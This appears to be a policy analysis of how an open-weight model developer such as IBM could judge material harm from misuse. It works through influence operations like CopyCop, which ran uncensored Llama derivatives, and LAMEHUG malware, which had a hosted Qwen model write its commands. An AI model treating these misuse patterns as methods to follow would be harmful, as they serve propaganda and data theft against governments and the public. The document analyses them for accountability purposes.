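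Keeping the kinds of harm separate matters because an average can hide the worst of them. The 0.8 on AttaQ in IBM's release test is an average over seven categories, including violence, deception and discrimination. A model that scored 0.9 in six categories and 0.2 in the seventh would still average 0.8 and pass. Similarly, if staff averaged a death with zero financial loss and zero loss of privacy, the death would look like a moderate incident.

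The levels also have to be worded clearly enough for different people to apply them in the same way. A developer can test this by having two people separately rate the same 100 past cases. Suppose each person rates 20 cases as material, and their ratings match on 80 of the 100. They would then agree that 10 cases were material and disagree on 20 others. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that allows for chance, would be about 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The developer should then review the 20 disputed cases and rewrite the descriptions that caused the disagreements.

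### Three incidents under three methods

The differences are easiest to see in particular cases. Suppose that in each case below, investigators have confirmed that the wrongdoers used Granite and that its output caused the damage.

In the first case, a gang sends text messages that demand a $20 customs fee for a parcel that doesn't exist. Over five weeks, 40,000 people pay, and the gang takes $800,000. Sixteen banks each report 2,500 victims and $50,000 in losses, and none of them knows about the others' reports.

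In the second, intruders lock a hospital's patient records for three hours using a program that Granite wrote. Staff switch to paper and send six ambulances to another hospital. Doctors find no sign that any patient was harmed, and the extra work costs $90,000.

In the third, someone publishes an invented article saying that a city's tap water is poisoned. Five million people see it before the city denies it. Sales of bottled water don't rise, and the city's health line gets no more calls than usual.

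Suppose the developer has adapted the EU's rules for the numerical method. A harm is then material if victims lose more than $500,000, if someone dies or suffers considerable damage to their health, or if an essential service stops for more than four hours. For the third method, staff use the scale below and treat a harm as material if it reaches level 3 in any column.

| Level | Health | Money | Essential services | Public information |
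|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distress, or an injury that needs no treatment | Up to 1,000 people lose sums they can easily afford | The service slows down, but everyone gets it | Many people see a falsehood, with no sign that they act on it |
| 2 | An injury that needs treatment | Up to 10,000 people lose such sums, or fewer than ten lose much of their savings | Some people can't get a service that can wait | People act on the falsehood at little cost to anyone |
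| 3 | Death or lasting injury | More than 10,000 people lose such sums, or ten or more lose much of their savings | Some people can't get an urgent service when they need it | People act on the falsehood, and someone suffers serious loss or injury |

The results are as follows. The column for executives is a guess, since IBM has published no decisions.

| Incident | Executives' judgement | Fixed numbers | Severity scale |
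|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel fraud, one bank's report | Probably not material | Not material: $50,000 | Not material: level 2 for money |
| Parcel fraud, all 16 reports | Could go either way | Material: $800,000 | Material: level 3 for money |
| Hospital outage | Probably material | Not material: three hours, nobody injured | Material: level 3 for services |
| False article about water | Could go either way | Not material: no loss | Not material: level 1 for information |

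The methods differ most on the hospital case. Most people would be alarmed to learn that an attacker had turned ambulances away, even if no patient was harmed. Under the fixed numbers, the case doesn't count because the outage was an hour too short. It would have counted under the EU's 30-minute limit for cloud services, but so would many short failures at libraries and tax offices if the developer had defined "essential service" loosely. The scale avoids this problem because it depends on whether anybody urgently needed the service. It has no special authority. Whoever wrote the third column made the same judgement that the executives would otherwise make, but made it earlier, in public, and without knowing whose product would be involved.

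The definition requires harm, and the city checked sales and calls after the false article and found no effect. If it had not checked, the right entry would be "unknown", not level 1. Executives' judgments are hardest to predict in this case. An executive could reasonably think it significant because malicious misinformation is the first example in IBM's policy, the article had five million views, and reporters may be calling. View counts would not establish whether the article caused harm, and measures designed for influence campaigns may do better.

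### Adding up linked events

Combining reports changes the result only for the parcel fraud. A team that closes each report as it arrives will reject all 16 reports of the fraud, although together they meet the threshold.

The EU's regulation treats several incidents as one if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together exceed the financial limit. The banks' reports would meet these conditions. But the rule adds up only financial loss, so if the same intruders locked the systems of four hospitals for three hours each, the outages would not count as 12 hours. A developer who uses fixed numerical thresholds should also add up lost hours and injuries.

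Staff also need to interpret "the same root cause" carefully when the weights are public. If they said that the root cause was Granite's ability to write convincing messages, every fraud that used Granite would belong to one incident. A popular model would soon pass any limit, and the finding would show only that the model was popular. It is better to link events by the people behind them, or by a shared derivative, web address or bank account. Where staff can't identify the people, a shared derivative is often the best clue.

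Total losses don't reflect how the harm was distributed among victims. The pension gang stole $4,000 from each of 80 people using emails that Granite wrote. The total was $320,000, below the $500,000 threshold. The fixed thresholds would therefore exclude this case but include a fraud in which nobody lost more than $20, even though the pension fraud seems more serious.

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, described a disagreement about how to value harm. As Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, one approach treats each further day of disability as worse than the last, so one person disabled for a year is a greater harm than 365 people disabled for a day each. Simply adding up the days makes the two equal. Both views are arithmetically sound, so a developer has to choose. The scale above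 gives weight to both by counting either a very large number of small losses or a small number of ruinous ones. The pension fraud reaches level 3 because it caused a small number of ruinous losses.

### When executives judge their own product

Executives who decide whether harm is material are judging a product that their company wants people to use. A finding of material harm creates urgent work and may lead to a public statement that worries customers and that lawyers can quote. The company avoids these problems, at least at first, if the executives find no material harm. This incentive can lead even an honest executive to give too much weight to a reassuring detail.

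Khlaaf and Myers West make a broader version of this objection. They draw on Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and public institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable. They argue that AI companies have taken over that decision. But they write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, where a wrong threshold can kill people, and much less is at stake in a voluntary reporting policy. No public body has set a threshold for the misuse of small open-weight models, so IBM has not replaced a public threshold with its own. Their argument is still a reason to publish the criteria, because people who might be harmed can't object to a threshold they haven't seen.

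Numbers alone can't replace executives' judgement, because some serious harms have no natural price or quantity. A woman whose neighbours receive fabricated sexual stories about her may lose no money and need no doctor. A family whose medical records appear online can't say how many dollars their privacy was worth. A policy that counts only dollars, injuries and hours would count these harms as zero. The developer could assign a price, say $10,000 for each exposed medical record, but that figure would itself be a judgement by the company, and a less visible one.

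A numerical limit does not remove the conflict of interest either, because the company chooses the limit and its staff decide which losses to include and which reports to combine. In the parcel fraud, if staff decided not to link the banks' reports, the $800,000 loss would be recorded as 16 cases of $50,000 that each look harmless. It is better to use judgement only in the cases that need it and to make it harder to abuse.

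### Safeguards on the decision

The easiest improvement is to write down the criteria. IBM could replace "relevance and significance" with a short list of questions: how many people were harmed, how badly, whether they can recover, whether an essential service failed, and whether the harm is continuing. The list should leave out the effect on IBM's reputation, because executives will consider that anyway. The list does not dictate a result, but executives will find it harder to ignore an awkward fact if they have to answer each question in writing.

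The policy could go further and presume that certain harms are material unless executives give written reasons to the contrary. Sensible candidates include a death, a lasting injury, an interruption to emergency care or the water supply, and losses above a fixed total. Fixed numbers work best in a presumption because a case that falls below them can still be judged material. Under such a rule, the hospital outage would be presumed material from the first day, and the pension fraud would still be considered even though it fell short of the total. The list should be short, because if most reports met a presumption, staff would soon write the same excuse for all of them.

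IBM sets its executives no time limit for deciding whether harm is material, whereas the SEC forbids unreasonable delay. A developer could require a decision within five business days of receiving a report, which the Paul Hastings figures suggest is demanding but possible. The default when the time runs out matters just as much. Treating an undecided case as not material would let busy executives dispose of it by ignoring it, whereas treating it as material until someone decides otherwise would give them a reason to read the file. The second default would cause occasional false alarms inside the company, but these are tolerable because IBM's policy doesn't require IBM to publish anything about a critical incident.

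An outside reviewer addresses the conflict of interest most directly. This could be a retired judge, an academic or a specialist from a security firm, serving a fixed term so that the company can't dismiss them after one unwelcome opinion. The reviewer should read files after the executives decide, so that the review doesn't delay the response, and should be able to publish the number of disagreements without naming victims. The company would still pay the reviewer and choose what went into the file. The expense is trivial for a firm of IBM's size, and a small developer might share a reviewer with others.

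The reviewer needs a record of the cases the company rejected, because a biased decision would do its damage there. ComplianceHub.Wiki gives similar advice about the SEC's rule, telling companies to write down why they found an incident immaterial when they make that decision. An entry can simply list the date, the harm as reported, the ratings, the reason, and the name of the person who decided. Company lawyers may object because a victim could later obtain the record in court, but a company that made a reasonable decision will usually be better off with its reasons on paper.

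A small random check of that record would not be enough. If the company rejects 100 cases in a year and gets five wrong, a reviewer who reads ten at random has only about a 42 per cent chance of seeing any of those five. It makes more sense to read every case at level 2, where the disputed decisions are likely to be, and a random sample of the rest.

A small developer that can manage only two of these safeguards should probably choose the presumptions and the record. The presumptions catch the worst harms even when executives are reluctant, and the record lets the company reopen a case if a later report shows it was larger than it first seemed.

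## Applying the definition to malicious misinformation

Harm is hardest to prove in IBM's first example of critical misuse. The city in the tap-water example could check whether people had reacted to the false article, but there is no check that simple when a foreign government spends two years trying to make voters tired of supporting Ukraine.

### Terms for false content

**Misinformation** is false or misleading information, whatever the person spreading it believes. **Disinformation** is false information spread to deceive. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* distinguishes the two by intent, as do many other works. An **influence operation** is an effort to influence public or political debate, or official decisions, that relies at least partly on covert activity. This definition comes from *The Breakout Scale*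 (Nimmo, 2020), a method for comparing such operations.

"Malicious misinformation" is an awkward term because "misinformation" does not imply intent, so "malicious" has to be added to indicate it. But malice differs from an intention to deceive. A man who invents stories about film stars to earn advertising money means to deceive his readers but may wish nobody any harm. A mother who tells other parents that bleach cures their children's illness may believe it, and her posts could kill a child. IBM's examples are not exhaustive, so her posts could still count as critical misuse, but staff looking for malice would probably overlook them.

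The term also leaves out operations that spread true information. In 2016 Russian military intelligence, the GRU, stole and leaked genuine emails from the US Democratic National Committee. If someone used Granite to sort a stolen archive and write posts about it, the operation could be malicious without containing any misinformation. IBM's example would be clearer as "disinformation and other covert influence operations".

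### From output to harm

Suppose a group uses Granite to write 1,000 false articles about a candidate. The articles do the kind of harm people usually fear only if readers see them, some of those readers believe them, some who believe them act differently, and somebody is worse off as a result. There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before it.

Output is the easiest to measure. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company that ran fake social media accounts, employed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI has since made influence campaigns faster and larger. Graphika, the firm that published the report, says the content is still low quality.

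The best measurement comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025), a study of DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September, they began using a language model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, with a slant they specified. The researchers had downloaded nearly everything the site published, so they could compare 22,889 articles from before and after the change.

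The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline, because output had slumped in the two months before the switch and comparing the new rate with the slump would have exaggerated the effect. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers used a program that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of those shares,

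H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if an article keeps to one topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more ground.

Audience figures are easy to find but hard to interpret. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen the IRA's posts on Facebook. Nimmo points out that this figure left out every other platform and did not show how often each person saw the posts. Such figures may also include the operators' own fake accounts. Some campaigns have almost no audience. According to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*, most articles on REST Media, a site that promoted itself through a Russian distribution network, had drawn fewer than 1,000 views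 when the site closed in March 2026.

Researchers have mostly studied beliefs through surveys. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, persuaded American readers and, with some human editing, could be as persuasive as real foreign propaganda. Wack and colleagues ran a similar test on DC Weekly. They chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and assigned them to 880 American adults, who then rated how much they agreed with the main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above its starting level. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

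So the operators produced more articles without each one becoming clearly less persuasive, but they did not necessarily persuade 2.4 times as many people. The participants read the articles because the researchers asked them to, whereas someone scrolling on a phone may never open one. The survey also recorded opinions straight after reading, so it did not measure whether any effect lasted. Repetition might make a campaign more effective than a single article. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes it as well established that people tend to find a claim truer when they have met it before, and AI makes it easy to repeat one claim in many different wordings.

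DC Weekly's model was not open-weight. One article included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own service. OpenAI could in principle have found and closed the account. The study is therefore good evidence about AI-written propaganda, but not about whether open weights make it worse.

People sometimes act on false stories. Arsonists in Britain set fire to mobile-phone masts after reading that 5G was dangerous, which is clearly harm to property. More often, a story's effect is unclear. In November 2023, Russian propagandists spread a false story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that JD Vance, then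 a US senator, repeated the story when explaining why he opposed further aid. He might have opposed the aid just as firmly if he had never heard it.

Election results are no easier to interpret. The same network aimed several dozen false stories at Hungary before its 2026 election. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, Moscow's closest partner in the EU, lost that election. If the network wanted to keep him in power, it failed, but the result doesn't show whether the stories won him any votes.

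Research published in 2026 has not filled this gap. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) released false narratives into artificial networks and tested ways to counter them. Such experiments can help a platform plan its defences, but they involved no real people who could be misled or hurt. Bloomberg's investigation covers real campaigns and shows how much they published and who repeated it, but it does not measure what the audience did next. None of these works traces an AI-written campaign to an injury, a financial loss or a changed vote.

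### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who was head of investigations at Graphika when he published the scale, designed it for people who have to judge an operation while it is still running. They can see where the content has spread, but they can't survey the audience before and after, and they rarely know what the operators wanted. Nimmo calls the place where operators first post content the insertion point, and each move into a new community a breakout.

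| Category | How far the content has spread | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign on Twitter that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | A pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on three platforms, which got reactions only from its own accounts |
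| Three | Several communities on several platforms | "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a Washington pizzeria, before newspapers reported it |
| Four | Mainstream news media | A fake website's story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians, who repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group "fake" |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leak of the Democrats' emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

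An operation's category can change over time. The IRA reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it was active on only one platform, with a limited breakout.

A developer of an open-weight model could use this scale because it depends on public posts, not the developer's logs. Two analysts with the same posts should usually choose the same category. But the scale ranks spread and potential impact, not harm. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to avoid measuring changes in people's behaviour, and Nimmo warns that a breakout need not have any actual impact. For example, a politician may repeat a false claim in a debate without convincing anyone. Hostile news coverage that exposes an operation can also raise it to Category Four.

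Even Category Six does not require harm. In May 2016 the IRA organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and one invitation encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still places the operation in Category Six, because an analyst who found it beforehand would have needed to raise the alarm. He lets analysts lower the rating afterwards. The rallies would not qualify under IBM's policy.

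A case can also rank low on the Breakout Scale and still cause material harm. If the mother's advice about bleach stayed in a private group of 300 parents and one child died, the case would be in Category One and the harm would be material. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* notes that some operations don't need a large audience. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the closed model Claude, reported that a customer had used Claude to run fake personas that promoted political views for paying clients. Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate operations that work by building relationships and joining communities. A developer should therefore use the Breakout Scale to decide which reports to investigate first, and look elsewhere for evidence of harm.

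### The CopyCop network

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an influence operation with an open-weight model. CopyCop is the American security company's name for the Russian network that Microsoft and others call Storm-1516, the same network that targeted Hungary. The company believes that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Moscow, very likely runs the websites with support from the GRU and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that the US Treasury has sanctioned the centre for directing and subsidising disinformation about candidates in the 2024 election.

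Recorded Future found at least 200 new CopyCop websites in 2025. Including another 94 aimed at Germany, it puts the total for the year to September at more than 300. Most posed as local news outlets, including 141 French sites and 35 American ones. The operators filled them with real news rewritten by a language model, so that the sites would look genuine when the operators later planted an invented story. Only six of the 35 American sites had carried such a story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were still republishing ordinary news.

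Nobody outside the network is known to have examined the model itself, so Recorded Future had to assemble the identification from several clues:

- The operators had left some of the model's remarks in published articles. In one, the model gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge and mentioned a request to format the text for a computer program.
- In a French television interview, Dougan showed a program that called Ollama, which runs models locally.
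- A web address linked to Dougan displayed the login page of a tool that people often use with such models.
- At a public discussion in Moscow, Dougan said that he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.
- The *Washington Post* had already reported that the network used Llama 3 on its own servers, and both the newspaper and the US Treasury said that the GRU had paid for the servers.

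Recorded Future then looked for uncensored versions of a small Llama model with a similar knowledge cutoff. It named dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, the two most popular on Hugging Face and in Ollama's catalogue, as the likely candidates.

The program and the login page suggest that the network ran its own model, but they don't identify which one, because Ollama can run hundreds. Dougan's statement and the newspaper's reporting point to Llama. The main evidence for the two derivatives is their popularity, which is a weak reason to accuse the person who published either of them. Recorded Future also calls the parent model Llama 3 in most places but Llama 3.1 in one. On the confidence scale suggested earlier for investigators, the network's use of a Llama derivative is probable, and its use of either of these two in particular is only possible.

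Some of the content reaches a large audience. According to Recorded Future, CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on Nimmo's scale and have reached Category Five. Meduza reports that Bloomberg counted more than 190 invented stories from the network between August 2023 and spring 2026, and that the network produced them twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. One account on X with more than 630,000 followers posted almost 60 of them. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that one post with a false story about Moldova's president drew at least 2.3 million views.

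However, these are the planted stories, and the Llama model seems to have written mainly the filler around them. Recorded Future thinks the centre in Moscow, and sometimes Dougan, prepared the planted stories separately. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that the network's new AI-generated articles received little or no amplification on social media. The yacht story, which took the network into American politics, appeared on DC Weekly in late 2023, when the site apparently used GPT-3. Meta did not release Llama 3 until April 2024, so the story's success cannot have depended on it.

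The division is not absolute. In June 2025 a CopyCop site called Silver City News published an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack that was supposedly imminent. The text ended with a language model's note describing its rewrite as clear and concise, so a model had evidently edited at least one planted story. Two other Russian networks also spread the story, but Recorded Future reports no effect on readers.

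### Is CopyCop a critical misuse incident?

IBM's policy covers only Granite, so suppose that Meta had adopted the same policy for Llama, word for word.

| Element | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a covered model | The operator's statement, software on his machine and press reports | Probably met, if the policy covers derivatives |
| Malicious misinformation | Forged documents, invented witnesses and fake newspapers | Met for the planted stories; less clear for slanted rewrites of real news |
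| Real-world harm | False accusations against named people; no measured change in votes or policy | Likely for some individuals; unknown for the public |
| "Leads to" | The model wrote filler and edited at least one planted story | Unknown |
| Material | No agreed measure of the damage | Unknown |

Harm to individuals deserves more attention than it usually gets. CopyCop's videos falsely accused Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse, and one of its sites put a real Romanian journalist's name on an article he had not written. An investigator can ask these people what happened to them, which is far easier than measuring the opinions of a whole country. But making a video with an invented victim requires AI tools other than a text model, and Recorded Future does not connect Llama with these accusations. A text model could have written the article published under the journalist's name, though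 there is no proof that one did.

Under a strict reading of the definition, nobody has shown that this was a critical misuse incident, but recording that it was not one would be equally wrong. A developer should keep the case open because saved prompts from Dougan's servers could show that the model wrote the stories that hurt people. Until then, executives would have to decide what to do about a state-funded network of 300 fake websites whose effects nobody has measured.

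### Should reach or a hostile state be enough?

One answer is to stop requiring proof of harm for this kind of misuse. If investigators can hardly ever prove the effects of propaganda, IBM's first example may never apply to the campaigns people most associate with it. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, say it is extremely hard to develop informed policy without a way to measure generative AI's material impacts. A company that waits for such measurements may do nothing during the election the propagandists are trying to influence.

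Governments already act on less. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, studied 77 of the network's operations and described the network as liable to affect public debate, without having to show that it had changed anyone's vote. In March 2026 the agency classed another campaign, aimed at France's municipal elections, as foreign digital interference. According to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*, the evidence included technical features that four websites shared and coordinated promotion by accounts that looked fake. A developer could adopt a similar approach with this wording:

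Any use of a Granite model to produce false or misleading content is a critical misuse incident if at least one million people have viewed the content or a foreign government has directed or paid for it.

CopyCop would qualify if it had used Granite, but so would some much less important cases. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels that post political videos in English and Russian. Some of these channels may be content farms run for profit. If Granite had written misleading scripts for them, a rule based on views would rank them far above most propaganda. Operators can also inflate view counts with fake accounts, and might welcome a public statement from IBM that their campaign was critical. The clause about governments would cover a state campaign with no audience. The rule as a whole would miss a domestic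 campaign seen by 900,000 people and the private group where a child died. Finding proof of a government's role may also take months.

The main objection is that this wording turns a test of harm into a judgement about speech. Suppose that a campaigner against military aid uses Granite to write a post, gets a figure wrong, and ten million people see it. He has hurt nobody in any way that an investigator could show. Yet IBM's executives would have to decide whether his political argument was misleading, and would then list him beside the GRU. Popular speech would receive the closest scrutiny simply because it was popular. A policy that kept to harm might say:

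Using a Granite model to produce content that the user knows to be false is a critical misuse incident if people act on the content and, as a result, someone is injured, loses money, or is prevented from voting or using a public service.

This would cover a message that sends voters to the wrong polling station, provided that some of them missed the vote. It would exclude the campaigner, but it would also miss CopyCop, on present evidence, and probably the false story of February 2026 that linked France's president, Emmanuel Macron, to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, counted 38,000 posts and 20.4 million views for that story, and the French foreign ministry's account had to deny it. The story damaged Macron's reputation, a kind of harm the wording omits. The condition about knowledge would exclude the mother who believed in bleach. Large campaigns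 would benefit most from such a rule, because their effects are spread over too many people to trace.

The objection about speech is convincing as a reason not to label a campaign critical on reach alone. It is a poor reason to ignore the campaign. EU DisinfoLab, a research group, offers investigators a form with separate questions about content and behaviour, and about what is harmful and what is illegal. That separation helps here, because staff can establish that a newspaper is fake, or that a government is secretly paying for it, without deciding whether aid to Ukraine is a good idea. IBM could use deceptive behaviour to decide when to investigate, and keep harm as the test for the label:

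IBM will investigate credible reports that a covert campaign has used a Granite model, meaning one that impersonates real people or organisations, runs networks of fake accounts, or hides a government's support. IBM will class the campaign as critical if its use of the model led to material harm to identifiable people, the conduct of an election or a public service.

"Harm to identifiable people" includes damage to reputation, so the journalist and the president would have grounds to claim harm if Granite had written the false article. The wording would still lead to mistakes. IBM might investigate dissidents, who sometimes run fake accounts to hide from the police. The mother's posts are not covert, so staff would have to handle them under the general definition. Many investigations would end with "unknown" in the harm column, as CopyCop's does. But an unnecessary investigation takes some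 staff time, whereas a false public accusation of running propaganda could itself do serious harm.

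## Applying the definition to foreign-backed cyber operations

IBM's second example of critical misuse, "foreign-backed offensive cybersecurity operations", is hard to apply because it combines three claims that need separate evidence: someone carried out an offensive operation, a state backed it, and that state was foreign. Investigators do usually have more evidence in a cyber operation than in a propaganda campaign. Intruders leave programs and records on the computers they enter, and the owner can often say when a machine stopped working or which files someone copied.

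### An operation, a state, and a foreign one

The word "offensive" excludes defenders who use attackers' techniques, such as a firm hired to test a bank's network. It is less clear whether the word includes spying. Some governments reserve it for operations that disrupt or destroy something, and use another term for copying secrets. Under that usage, the theft of a ministry's files would not match IBM's example. Most readers would call any break-in offensive, but IBM could remove the ambiguity by adding "including espionage".

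State backing comes in degrees. Suppose that intruders attack a water company:

| What the state did | Is the operation state-backed? |
|---|---|
| Its own intelligence officers carried out the attack | Yes |
| It paid a contractor and chose the target | Yes |
| It gave a group of volunteers money or tools, and they chose the target | Yes, in the ordinary sense of the word |
| Its police knew who the gang were and left them alone because they attacked only foreigners | Doubtful |
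| Its police looked for the gang and failed to find them | No |

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private group's attack counts as the state's own if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Money alone would not normally be enough. "Backed" is a looser word in everyday English, and IBM does not define it. A developer could sensibly count active support as backing but not toleration, because toleration leaves no trace on a victim's computers and counting it would classify many ordinary ransomware gangs as state-backed.

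IBM also does not say to whom the state must be foreign. If it means foreign to IBM, an American company, the example covers a French agency that hacks French journalists but not an American agency that hacks an Iranian port. If it means foreign to the victim, the example covers the American operation but not the French one. People use Granite all over the world, so every government is domestic to some of them. It would be clearer to drop "foreign" and say only "state-backed". IBM might hesitate because it could then have to examine US government operations that it may not be free to discuss, but the general definition already covers those operations.

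### How investigators name the attacker

Analysts attribute cyber operations largely by what attackers reuse. They compare malware with older samples, find out who rented the servers it contacted, note the operators' working hours, and ask who would want the stolen material. Government agencies may also use intercepted messages or an informant's account, which they seldom publish.

Attackers can fake some of these clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that resembled North Korean work, and some analysts at first suspected North Korea. In October 2020 the United States charged officers of Russia's GRU with the attack.

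Language models weaken another clue, the programmer's personal habits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian operators used against Ukrainian organisations. Comments in its code explain that certain blocks do nothing, which suggests that the operators asked a model for harmless-looking filler. Those comments can show an analyst that a model wrote the code, but not what language the operator speaks. The analyst may also be unable to identify the model. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that people who run open weights themselves can switch off watermarks and avoid having their activity logged.

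Agencies commonly grade their attributions as low, moderate or high confidence. Low means the information is thin or doubtful, moderate means it is credible but has too little corroboration, and high means good information from several sources agrees. These grades describe the quality of the evidence, so a developer should not convert "moderate" into a percentage. It should record the grade, who gave it and when. Because IBM has no intelligence service, it will rarely be able to improve on someone else's finding.

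### The LAMEHUG case

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers sent the emails from accounts they had taken over and posed as ministry officials. An attached archive contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. CERT-UA published its findings a week later in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

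Its parent agency, SSSCIP, gives an English account in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). The program was designed to start when a victim opened the attachment. It would record details of the computer and its network, search three of the user's folders for office documents, text files and PDFs, and send copies to the attackers. Some versions were disguised as AI image generators. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, explains that these versions led the user through making a picture while stealing data in the background.

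None of that was new, but the program got its commands in a new way. Instead of containing the commands for these tasks, it sent plain-language descriptions of them to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran whatever commands came back without checking them.

The attackers used the model through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens, the codes that identify a user to the service. Using a host was practical because the model has 32 billion parameters and, at two bytes each, takes up about 64 gigabytes, far too much for an email attachment. Depending on a host also gave defenders an opportunity, because such a program stops receiving commands if the host blocks its tokens.

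The model's contribution was modest. A competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware. Generating new commands for each infection might make the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, but the attackers could have varied the commands in other ways. *MITRE*, an Infosecurity Magazine article on a talk by two researchers from the American research organisation MITRE, describes LAMEHUG as a "primitive" testbed for future attacks. But Google Threat Intelligence Group considers LAMEHUG a milestone because it was the first malware the group had seen query a language model in live operations. The group also found later versions that its developers had disguised better.

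CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that SSSCIP says is "controlled by Russian special services". The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA did not explain why it made this link. Some later accounts sound more certain because they name APT28 without stating a confidence level. These include Google Threat Intelligence Group's account and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. But AI Incident Database's *APT28* page calls the link "purported".

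A developer should not count each of these as a separate confirmation. *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (Simonovich, 2025) and the AI Incident Database both repeat CERT-UA's grade. Google may have its own evidence, since it says it discovered in June that the group was using the malware, before CERT-UA received its reports. But Google does not publish the reasons for its attribution either.

The damage is the least certain part. SSSCIP gives no number of infected computers, description of stolen files or estimate of losses. MITRE ATT&CK lists what the program *can* collect. Google Threat Intelligence Group classes it as "observed in operations", which means that attackers used it, but not necessarily that they succeeded. None of these accounts identifies a document the attackers obtained.

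### Would it have been a critical misuse incident?

The attackers could have chosen Granite instead, since IBM lists a Granite 4 model with 30 billion parameters, nearly the size of the Qwen model. LAMEHUG did not need one of the world's most capable models, so IBM cannot assume that its preference for smaller models keeps Granite out of such operations.

The evidence that the program used the model would be strong, because the program requests a published model from a host by its public name, and the host's records could confirm that the model responded. The evidence that the operation was offensive is also good, provided that "offensive" includes espionage. CERT-UA has moderate confidence that the operation was state-backed, and Russia is foreign to both Ukraine and IBM.

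Establishing the causal link first requires showing that the attackers stole something. If they did, the model contributed substantially, because it wrote the commands that selected and copied the files. A stricter reader could object that the theft would have happened anyway, because the attackers would have written the commands themselves without a model.

LAMEHUG therefore closely matches IBM's example but, on the public evidence, does not meet the definition. Other operations could match the example and definitely fail the harm test, for instance if an employee deleted the email or the program copied only trivial files. These would not be critical incidents, because IBM wrote only that critical misuse "may include" such operations.

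IBM could use a match with the example as a reason to ask the victim what happened. Asking is more likely to work here than in a propaganda case, because a ministry can examine its own computers. But a country at war is very unlikely to tell an American company which of its defence files the enemy has read. It might confirm that it lost confidential files without describing them, and IBM could accept such a statement from CERT-UA while recording that it had not seen the evidence.

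### A prototype and a campaign with logs

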